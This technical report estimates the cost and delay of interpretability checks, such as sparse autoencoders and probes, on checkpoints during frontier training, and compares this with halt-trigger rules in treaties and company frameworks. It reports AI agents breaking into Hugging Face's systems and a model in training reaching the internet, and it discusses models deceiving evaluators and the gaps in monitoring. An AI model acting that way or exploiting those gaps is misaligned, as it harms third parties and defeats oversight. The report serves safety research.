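# Cost and delay of interpretability checks on checkpoints during a frontier training run

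## What a check during training has to do, and how its delay is counted

An interpretability check during training examines the internal computations of an AI model before its training is finished. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it, rather than from its answers alone. The developer uses the check to decide whether to continue, change, or stop the training run.

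Interest in such checks comes largely from a worry about deception. Developers judge a model mainly by what it writes and does in tests, so a model that had learned to behave well only when tested would pass. Evidence from inside the model might expose it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on how well they can look inside it, and on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". Together, these suggest a rule that developers look inside the model as it trains and stop if a condition agreed in advance, called a halt trigger, is met.

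Timing is difficult because a halt trigger has to fire before training has gone much further, but the tools for reading a model's internals fit only the version of the model researchers built them on.

### How a frontier run proceeds

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have trillions of weights. In pre-training, the long first phase of training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts the token that follows each one in a calculation called the forward pass. The backward pass then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training takes weeks or months.

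Post-training is everything after that. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program using a code editor. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Post-training does more than pre-training to shape a model's behaviour, though most of the model's knowledge comes from pre-training.

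Developers periodically save a copy of all the model's weights, called a checkpoint, so that a run can resume after a hardware failure. An analyst can also study a checkpoint while training continues, because its saved weights don't change. Running text through a checkpoint produces activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Most interpretability tools work on these activations, which differ from one token to the next.

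### Feature dictionaries and probes

At any one layer of the network, the activations for a single token form a list of several thousand numbers, $x$. Single entries in the list seldom mean anything a person could name. A feature dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, re-describes the list as a sum of a few items from a much longer list of directions, the features. In its basic form it is a small network of its own:

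$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature on this token (ReLU sets negative values to zero), and $\hat{x}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the original activations. Researchers fit the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ on many activations by minimising $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once. The result is a list of thousands or millions of unnamed features. To name a feature, a person or another AI model reads the passages where it is strongest and writes a label, such as "French legal text" or, with luck, "concealing a mistake". The method appeals to people worried about problems they haven't anticipated, because nobody has to specify beforehand what the dictionary should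 find.

A probe is far simpler. Researchers collect examples with a known label, say honest and deceptive answers, and fit a small classifier on the activations, often no more than

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Fitting $w$ and $b$ can take minutes, and applying them costs next to nothing. The price is that somebody must have thought of the property in advance and had examples of it. A probe for deception that researchers built from staged lies may or may not respond to a kind of deception that nobody staged.

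Probes and feature dictionaries are both fitted to activations from a particular checkpoint. Further training changes the weights, so the same sentence produces different activations, and the direction $w$ that picked out deception in March may pick it out less well in April. An analyst can keep the probe frozen and accept an unknown loss of accuracy, or refit it at each checkpoint and accept the delay. The same choice arises with feature dictionaries, but refitting them is much more work.

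### What agreements and company frameworks require

Published rules for stopping a training run are mostly based on what a model can do or has done, and contain little about what someone might find by examining its internals.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent superhuman AI from being built until people know how to build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer must submit the training code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written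 approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. During an approved run, the coalition's technical body can ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

Article IV, which contains these powers, sets no check interval (the training time between one checked checkpoint and the next). The developer hands over checkpoints on request, and the draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex still to be written. The article doesn't mention evidence from inside the model either, although an inspector with a checkpoint could presumably run a probe on it. The clause would rarely apply to a frontier run, because the ban would prohibit the run first. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

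Their reasons for capping computation also matter for halt triggers. They would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but nobody can predict these with confidence before training, and they regard the inner workings of current models as effectively opaque. They also want training to stop before a dangerous model exists, because after that governments would have to control the model's use as well as its training. Someone who shares their view of interpretability will not want a treaty to depend on it, though someone more hopeful could still use the checkpoint clause as it stands.

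Company policies are structured similarly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. Eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set conditions for halting development. METR describes this as a commitment to halt if capabilities of concern emerge before the company can put suitable protections in place. Nine address when to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

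The passages on thresholds that METR quotes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concern capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 pairs each capability threshold with required safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical level, regardless of release plans. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 includes thresholds for misalignment, but these are also levels of capability. None of the quoted passages makes evidence from a model's internals a condition for stopping training. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so for Anthropic this holds only as of the date of METR's comparison.

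An early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set an unusually definite schedule, with evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled. If a run uses computation at a steady pace, this rule spaces the checks further and further apart, and the last interval can take up the whole second half of the run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), written to meet Californian and European law and published in May, is looser. Under it, risk assessment "may take place" during development, while the evaluations it describes come before deployment. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its most serious risks, but the newer framework also defines three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier when, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written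 reasoning. Behavioural tests would be much less useful against such a model, which would strengthen the case for looking inside it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) comes closest to a stop rule that starts from internal evidence. The company issued it in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and it had paused some of its training. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's tool use, available reasoning and full sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying concerning activity. For the highest-priority alerts, which indicate a likely violation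 of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

This rule sets a time limit for halting a run, and activations can trigger the process. But the activation reading only starts an investigation. The run pauses only if a security breach is likely, which depends on the model's conduct. The rule covers RL training and evaluations in which models of a certain capability use tools, but not pre-training. It also covers only what the model does during the run. An analyst with a checkpoint can test the model in situations that the training tasks never present, which a monitor on live output cannot do.

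In later texts, OpenAI asks for more evidence but does not say that it must come from inside the model. The company introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation that its model Astra has to pass before wider internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier RL run continues, and treats full safety cases like those used in aviation as an aspiration. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, assigns sandboxes to the research stage and alignment tests to internal deployment.

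### The stages of turnaround time

Turnaround time, $T$, runs from the moment the developer saves a checkpoint to the moment somebody decides what to do about it. It is the sum of six stages:

$$T = t_{\text{save}} + t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{fit}} + t_{\text{label}} + t_{\text{examine}} + t_{\text{decide}}$$

Saving a checkpoint means writing its weights to storage and loading them onto the machines that will analyse them. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which can be copied in minutes on a good network, or longer if the copy has to go to an outside inspector. Next the analysts run the checkpoint on text and record its activations. The choice of text matters as much as the amount, because a feature that is active only in certain situations, such as when the model is hiding something from a supervisor, will not appear in a sample of encyclopaedia articles.

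The tools differ in how much fitting they need. A frozen probe skips this stage, a refitted probe needs fresh activations from its labelled examples, and a new feature dictionary needs activations from a very large number of tokens and its own training run. Labelling applies mainly to dictionaries, because a person or a model has to name the features before they are useful. The next stage is examination, which means working out which features or scores have changed since the last checkpoint, on what inputs, and whether the change has an innocent explanation. The length of this stage is hard to bound because it is research, and a surprising result tends to prompt further experiments.

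How long a decision takes depends on who makes it. OpenAI gives its teams half an hour. For a dispute between states about compliance, the MIRI draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, though a pause order from the technical body would not have to go through that procedure. Carrying out the decision need not add much delay. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI's control system can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order.

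OpenAI's live monitoring shows how short the delay is without the first four stages. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case in September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Those 18 minutes don't include the time spent fitting the activation probes, which OpenAI had built beforehand. OpenAI has to refit them whenever training changes the model enough to make them unreliable.

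### Three formulas for cost and delay

Let $I$ be the check interval, in days of training. A developer can organise the check in either of two ways.

With a blocking check, training waits for the result. Each cycle consists of $I$ days of training followed by $T$ days of waiting, so the share of calendar time that the checks consume is

$$\frac{T}{I+T}$$

For $I = 5$ days and $T = 1$ day, this is 1/6, or 16.7%. A run that needs 60 days of training then takes 72 days if the developer also waits for the check on the final checkpoint. The formula measures calendar time, not money. The chips can do other work while the run waits, if the developer has some ready.

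With a non-blocking check, training continues while the analysts work. The run loses no calendar time, but the model keeps changing. In the worst case an undesirable change arises just after the developer has saved a checkpoint. It goes unexamined until the next one, $I$ days later, and the decision takes a further $T$ days. So a change can go on for up to

$$I + T$$

before a halt, which is 6 days in the example. Under a blocking check the worst case is $I$, or 5 days of further training, because nothing moves during the sixth. At these values, then, blocking spends a sixth of the calendar to spare the model one day of training in its changed state. That is a poor bargain if the harm builds up gradually, and perhaps a good one if the model is about to get access to new tools or to the internet on the sixth day.

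The balance shifts with the two quantities:

| Check interval $I$ | Turnaround $T$ | Calendar time lost if blocking | Longest delay to a halt if non-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1 hour | 0.8% | 5 days 1 hour |
| 5 days | 1 day | 16.7% | 6 days |
| 2.5 days | 1 day | 28.6% | 3.5 days |
| 5 days | 10 days | 66.7% | 15 days |

Once turnaround is down to an hour, shortening it further barely reduces the delay, and only more frequent checks will help. A ten-day analysis makes blocking checks impractical. If the checks are non-blocking, two are always in progress at once, and both need staff and hardware.

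The third formula concerns computation. By the usual estimate, a forward pass through a model with $N$ weights takes about $2N$ operations per token and the backward pass about $4N$, so a training step costs roughly $6N$ per token and a forward pass a third of that. (In models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ counts those.) Collecting activations requires the forward pass alone. Doing so on $H$ tokens, for a model whose pre-training covers $D$ tokens, therefore costs

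$$\frac{2NH}{6ND} = \frac{H}{3D}$$

of the pre-training run. With $H$ at one billion and $D$ at 15 trillion, that comes to about 0.002%, and twenty such checks would cost less than a twentieth of one percent. Storage may be more of a nuisance. If a layer has 8,000 activations per token at two bytes each, a billion tokens fill 16 terabytes for that layer alone.

The formula leaves out fitting a dictionary, labelling its features and examining the result, which can take far more work than the collection does. OpenAI estimates that its live monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. A simple classifier adds very little computation to a forward pass, so most of that 20% presumably comes from the automated investigators behind it.

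The delay formulas also assume, optimistically, that the analysts recognise an undesirable change at the first checkpoint that contains it. If they miss it at $k$ checkpoints in a row, the longest delay with a non-blocking check grows to $(k+1)I + T$. In the example, two misses increase the longest delay from 6 days to 16.

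## Building a feature dictionary from scratch: Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how engineers recorded enough of the model's activations in one night to fit a feature dictionary. Goodfire measured the speeds itself, and it has a commercial interest in making the work look fast because it sells interpretability tools and research.

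Moonshot AI had already finished training the model, so this wasn't a check during a run. But a checkpoint from the middle of the run would have had just as many weights and taken about as long to process. Goodfire's account is therefore a fair guide to how long it takes to run a checkpoint on text and record its activations, which is one stage of turnaround time. It is much less useful for the later stages, because Goodfire fit a dictionary but doesn't report the number of features, the fitting time, the cost of labelling or any quality score.

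### Recording three billion tokens overnight

The simplest way to record activations is to load the model with ordinary research code, feed it text and save the numbers at the chosen layer. Goodfire estimates that this setup processes perhaps 100 tokens per second. At that speed, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days.

The engineers instead modified a copy of SGLang, an open-source inference server, to save activations as it ran. Companies use inference servers to answer many users' requests at once.

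A server handles text in two modes. In prefill, it processes existing text, and because every token is known in advance, the GPUs can work on thousands of them together. In decode, the model writes new text one token at a time, which is far slower per token. Building a feature dictionary requires only the model's activations on text, and existing text from any source will do, so Goodfire used only prefill.

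A check on deception may not get the full saving, because the most relevant text is probably what the checkpoint itself writes when it reasons and uses tools, and the checkpoint has to generate that text in decode mode first. Goodfire's speed does not include this step. An analyst could reuse transcripts from an earlier checkpoint, but the new checkpoint might have behaved differently.

The model is too large for one GPU, so the server splits each layer's calculation across eight. Goodfire saved the model's intermediate values just after the GPUs had combined their results, because saving them earlier would have left eight fragments to piece together. These values came from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

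Writing to disk is much slower than computing, and a GPU that waited for the disk would spend most of its time idle. Goodfire avoided the wait as follows:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and goes on with the forward pass. It also leaves a small note of where the copy is and which text it belongs to.
2. A separate program thread on the ordinary processor picks up the note, waits until the copy is complete, and moves the data into the computer's main memory.
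3. Another thread compresses the data and writes it to disk.

To keep the GPUs busy, the server joins unrelated texts into one long row and cuts long documents into chunks. The last thread also separates the texts again and records the position of every token, so that an analyst who later finds a strange feature can read the sentence that activated it.

With this arrangement, Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on one node of eight GPUs. At that rate, one node would need 59.5 hours to process 3 billion tokens, so ten nodes need just under six hours, as Goodfire says, or about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a less careful approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

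The roughly 33 terabytes of compressed storage that Goodfire reports is also plausible. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, which describes the model Kimi K2 Thinking was developed from, each layer outputs 7,168 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, 3 billion tokens would fill 43 terabytes before compression. Both figures are for only one of the model's 61 layers.

### The harvest as a share of pre-training

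Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* confirms that the reasoning model started from Kimi K2. The formula $H/(3D)$ then gives

$$\frac{3\times10^{9}}{3 \times 15.5\times10^{12}} \approx 0.0065\%$$

of the pre-training computation. Twenty such harvests over a run would come to 0.13%.

The formula counts operations, but a harvest probably uses its GPUs less efficiently than a training run does. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, so a forward pass takes about 64 billion operations, and 14,000 tokens per second means 112 trillion operations per second for each GPU. Goodfire doesn't name the GPU, but if it was Nvidia's H100, which has a rated peak of around 1,000 trillion, the harvest ran at roughly a ninth of the peak. Well-tuned training runs often reach three or four times that. The harvest's share of GPU-hours might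 therefore be 0.02% or 0.03%, which is still negligible.

Newer models take more compute. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (*Kimi K3*, July 2026) with 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them used per token. A forward pass through it takes a little over three times as much compute as one through Kimi K2. At the same efficiency, the overnight job would take about 19 hours on the same number of GPUs.

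### What the fitting minimises

The dictionary must still be trained on the recorded activations, and the choice of loss function affects both its quality and its cost.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted dictionaries to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with this loss, a refinement of the basic one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2\right]$$

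Here $M$ is the number of features, $w_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over tokens.

As in the basic loss, the second term penalises active features to keep the result readable. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

The penalty includes the factor $\lVert w_i\rVert_2$, the length of the direction, because without it the fitting could halve the penalty by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $w_i$, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

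The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and readability. Penalising strength also makes the dictionary underestimate the strength of active features. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty. Their dictionary keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token, sets the rest to zero and is trained only to minimise the reconstruction error. At Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, gave each feature its own threshold and penalised the number of active features, regardless of their strength.

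None of these losses measures whether a person can understand a feature, or whether the dictionary contains the features that matter for safety. Templeton and colleagues call their loss a proxy and say they have no principled way to balance accuracy and sparsity. So a low loss doesn't prove that the dictionary would show deception.

### What the fitting costs

Let $d$ be the width of the layer, 7,168 for Kimi K2. The encoder $W_e$ and the decoder $W_d$ each have $d \times M$ entries. Multiplying one of these matrices by the data for one token takes about $2dM$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per entry.

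Fitting involves six such products per token. The forward pass uses each matrix once. In the backward pass, each matrix needs one product to work out its own correction and another to pass the error back to its input. The total is

$$6 \times 2dM = 12\,dM$$

(The last product, back through the encoder to its input, matters only if the dictionary also learns an offset to subtract from the activations. Without such an offset the total is $10\,dM$.)

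Fitting a dictionary of a million features on Kimi K2 takes $12\,dM$, or 86 billion, operations per token. Collecting the activations takes one forward pass through the model, or 64 billion operations per token. Fitting therefore takes about 1.3 times as much compute as collecting, even though the model has a trillion weights and the dictionary has only two layers. The two take equal compute at roughly 740,000 features.

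The fitting would take eight hours for 3 billion tokens if it ran on the same 80 GPUs at the same rate of operations. The harvest brings the total to 14 hours. A blocking check of that length every five days would take up about 10% of the calendar, not counting the time needed to name and inspect features.

The eight hours could be an overestimate, since Lieberum and colleagues got about half the rated speed out of their chips, considerably more than the harvest probably did. It could also be an underestimate, because a million-feature dictionary for Kimi K2 has 14 billion weights and is awkward to split over many GPUs. Gao and colleagues found that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than their optimised one at the largest sizes.

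Much of the $12\,dM$ is avoidable, because if only a few dozen features out of a million are active on a token, nearly all the multiplications are by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips these, which leaves the encoder's forward product as the only full-size one. In theory this reduces the compute by up to a factor of six, to about $2\,dM$. Fitting a million features on Kimi K2 would then take less than a quarter of the compute of a forward pass per token.

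### More layers and wider dictionaries

A dictionary of a million features at one layer is modest for such a model. The following estimates cover only fitting, and they use the $12\,dM$ formula, 3 billion tokens of Kimi K2's activations, and 80 GPUs running at the same rate as in the harvest.

| What the analysts fit | Cost per token, in forward passes | Share of pre-training compute | Time on 80 GPUs |
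|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features, one layer | 0.18 | 0.001% | 1 hour |
| 1 million features, one layer | 1.3 | 0.009% | 8 hours |
| 16 million features, one layer | 22 | 0.14% | 5 days |
| 1 million features at each of 61 layers | 82 | 0.5% | 20 days |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 1 million features per layer | 1,300 | 8.5% | 325 days |

Harvesting more layers adds almost no computation, because a single forward pass produces the activations of every layer. However, storing the activations of all 61 layers takes about 2 petabytes, and each layer needs its own fit. A developer with 61 times as many GPUs could fit all the layers in the same eight hours. Using half a percent of the pre-training computation is manageable once, but doing so twenty times in a run would take 10%.

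The last row covers the cross-layer transcoder, which addresses a weakness of single-layer dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues believe that large models often spread one feature over several layers, so that a dictionary for any one layer captures only part of it. A transcoder predicts the output of part of the network from its input, whereas an ordinary dictionary reconstructs its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can use it to trace how one feature leads to another.

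The price is one decoder for every pair of layers that a feature could connect. For $L$ layers, the number of weights rises from $2LdM$ with separate dictionaries to

$$dM\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

which for 61 layers is 16 times as many. Skipping the zeros would help a great deal here, because most of the extra work is in the decoders. The 325 days are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

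The table also keeps the number of tokens fixed, but a wider dictionary needs more. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4 dictionaries, the number of tokens needed before the loss stopped improving grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$. Since the compute per token grows as $M$, the total compute grows as $M^{1.65}$, so doubling the width roughly triples it. They expect the exponent to change at some size, because otherwise each feature would eventually receive almost no data.

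Suppose that 3 billion tokens are just enough for a million features on Kimi K2, which nobody has shown. Sixteen million features at every layer would then take about half the computation of pre-training, and 32 million would take about 1.6 times the computation of pre-training. Templeton and colleagues similarly thought that finding all the features in all the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computation than training the model had. They called this untenable and asked for more efficient methods.

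### The large dictionaries of 2024 and what came after

Most of the detailed figures for large dictionaries date from 2024 and concern models now far behind the frontier. They are too old to show what a laboratory can afford today, but they still show how the costs arise. Some of the faults in the results may well persist in bigger dictionaries.

OpenAI's largest feature dictionary was for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues fitted 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, with the dictionary split into 512 parts. They lacked the compute to train until the loss stopped improving. They don't report GPU-hours, but the formula can be used to estimate roughly how long a fit of that size would take for Kimi K2. On Goodfire's 80 GPUs, it would take 71 days with full-size multiplications, or 12 days with the whole sixfold saving. Recording the activations would take a little over three days.

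The dictionary still missed a lot of the information in GPT-4's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced those activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of its pre-training compute. They also fitted the dictionary on passages of only 64 tokens, which they noted was potentially too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A plan to mislead a supervisor, for example, could easily take more than 64 tokens.

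Anthropic fitted dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so much of the computation used for fitting was wasted. OpenAI later reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. In Anthropic's dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, deception and the pursuit of power, but they cautioned that a model can represent deception without deceiving anybody. The text they used to fit the dictionaries contained no conversations in the format that Anthropic used to train the model as an assistant.

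Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) fitted more than 400 dictionaries to three open models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, covering every layer of the two smaller ones. It took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) of disk space.

They also report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process one batch when fitting a dictionary of 131,000 features. At 4,096 tokens per batch, a fit on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours. The TPUv3 was already old in 2024, so a developer today should be able to fit a dictionary of this size much faster.

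In 2025, work on dictionaries moved to larger open models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Goodfire fitted one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, and again did not publish the cost. The general one contains features for recognisable steps in reasoning, such as backtracking after a mistake. Google released Gemma Scope 2 the same year. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as a collection of dictionaries and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, whose largest model has 27 billion weights. Open collections with such wide coverage have therefore been limited to models far smaller than Kimi K2.

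### Naming a million features

Labelling can cost more than the harvest and the fitting together, depending on how carefully the developer wants to do it.

To label a million features, an AI model could read 20 passages of 100 tokens for each feature, or 2 billion tokens in total, and write a short label for each. If the model is as large as Kimi K2 and reads at Goodfire's prefill speed, the reading takes four hours on ten nodes. Writing the labels adds some decoding, which is slower. Labelling this way takes about as much compute as the harvest.

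A label may fit a feature's strongest examples and be wrong elsewhere. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop", because it scored explanations mainly on whether they covered the feature's active cases and gave little weight to false alarms. This is a serious fault if the label is used to trigger a halt. If a feature labelled "deceiving the user" is really active on any mention of deception, it could stop a run whenever the training data includes a detective story.

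Checking the labels takes more reading. For a handful of features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, rate roughly 1,000 activations each against the proposed description. At 100 tokens of context per activation, checking a million features this way would mean reading 100 billion tokens, 33 times Goodfire's harvest, which would take ten nodes more than eight days.

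Gao and colleagues considered a stricter test, in which GPT-4 predicts from a feature's label where the feature will be active. They judged it extremely expensive and mostly used a cheap method that describes a feature as a set of short word patterns. This method works for features that respond to particular phrases, but it would help little with anything as abstract as concealment.

A developer doesn't have to label every feature. Analysts could pick out features that are active on a set of suspicious transcripts and label a few thousand of them in minutes, but someone would first have to decide which transcripts are suspicious. The developer could also reuse a finished dictionary and its labels on later checkpoints, as long as the dictionary still fits their activations.

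### Storing fewer activations and replaying them

Most projects save activations to disk because they use them more than once. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model to regenerate them. With stored activations, they could also try several sparsity penalty settings on the same data. For a check during training, a developer needs the saved data only while the checkpoint is of interest and could delete them after a few days.

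In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) asked how many different activations a dictionary needs. They fixed the total number of activations processed during fitting at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion, and varied how many of these were distinct. This ranged from all of them to only a small stored set, the buffer, which the fitting went through 128 times. The main experiments used one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 features.

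As the buffer grew, the share of variation in the activations that the dictionary could reconstruct rose quickly and then levelled off. Beyond that point, replaying old activations was almost as good as collecting new ones. With 1.28 billion activations in total, the smallest dictionary needed a buffer of only 20 million, which cut storage by a factor of 64, from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. The largest needed 160 million, which cut storage by a factor of 8. Automatic scores for how well the features could be explained also held up at these buffer sizes. The same pattern appeared at other layers, in three Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights, and on mathematical text and program code. Each configuration in the main grid was run only once, so the size of the random variation between runs is unknown.

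Replay shortens the time analysts spend running the checkpoint and recording its activations. It doesn't shorten the fitting, because the dictionary still processes the full number of activations, including repeats. Labelling and examination also stay the same. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure the running time from start to finish.

The saving may also shrink at Kimi K2's scale. In their largest runs, the necessary buffer roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled. If that continued up to a million features, far beyond anything they tested, the buffer would have to hold between 1.3 and 2.6 billion activations. Compared with Goodfire's 3 billion, that would save little more than half at best. Harvesting would take between about two and a half and five hours instead of six, and fitting would still take eight.

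Rare features are a more serious concern for a check on deception. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent of each other, then a buffer of $U$ activations contains no example of it with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

Some features, such as one for deliberate concealment, might be active only once in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. A buffer of 20 million tokens would miss such a feature 82% of the time, and replaying the buffer would not help. Missing the feature would barely affect average reconstruction, so the measure that Koriagin and colleagues use to choose the buffer would not reveal the gap.

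## Following features through pre-training in open models

Goodfire's dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking describes one version of a finished model. An analyst checking a model during training also has to work out what has changed since the last checkpoint.

Researchers outside the large companies can follow features through pre-training only in models whose developers published checkpoints from the middle of training, and few developers do. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) lists which models qualify. BLOOM (176 billion parameters) has 21 intermediate checkpoints, and OLMo 2 (up to 13 billion) has nearly a thousand. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have none.

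Most of the research uses Pythia, a family of small language models from the research group EleutherAI. Each model has 154 checkpoints, with eleven from the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. If a run of that many steps took 60 days, 1,000 steps would take about ten hours. The largest Pythia model in the studies below has 6.9 billion weights, less than 1% of the trillion weights in Kimi K2.

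### Why two dictionaries are hard to compare

The features in a dictionary come in no particular order, so feature 4,000 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 4,000 in another. Matching them would be easy if both dictionaries contained the same features, but they may not. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that dictionaries fitted from different random starting points contain partly different features. There are many ways to break the same activations into short sums of features with about the same loss. One fit might produce a single feature for legal text where another produces separate ones for contracts and court rulings.

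If this week's dictionary has a feature for concealing a mistake and last week's has none, the model may have changed, or last week's fit may have missed a feature that was already there. If a tenth of the features in a million-feature dictionary had no counterpart in a second fit to the same checkpoint, an analyst would find 100,000 apparently new features even if the model had not changed. The analyst could measure this background rate by fitting two dictionaries to one checkpoint, at twice the cost.

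### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, avoided the problem by not following individual features. They took six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese and English model, from step 10 to the final step, 988,240. They fitted a separate dictionary of 32,768 features to the middle layer of each checkpoint, using about 130 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each fit took about an hour on two A100 GPUs, so all six took around 12 GPU-hours.

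The researchers then compared the kinds of feature at each checkpoint. They used a program to sort every feature by language, and sorted the first 100 by hand according to whether each was active on one word, a broader concept, or nothing recognisable. At step 100, features were active on seemingly random fragments of both languages. By step 10,000, many were active on one word in one language, and by the end more of them were active on a concept in both languages, such as the act of defining a term.

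Proportions like these should hardly depend on which features a fit finds. But they are little help in understanding any single feature, and a hand-sorted sample of 100 of the 32,768 features has a 0.3% chance of including the one that matters.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did try to follow individual features. They fitted separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints and four layers of two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million weights, which makes 56 dictionaries. To match them, they ran the same 20,000 tokens through consecutive checkpoints and recorded how strongly each feature was active on each token. For an old feature $u$ and a new feature $v$, with activations $a_u(s)$ and $a_v(s)$ on token $s$, the similarity is the ordinary correlation

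$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s \left(a_u(s)-\bar a_u\right)\left(a_v(s)-\bar a_v\right)}{\lVert a_u-\bar a_u\rVert\,\lVert a_v-\bar a_v\rVert}$$

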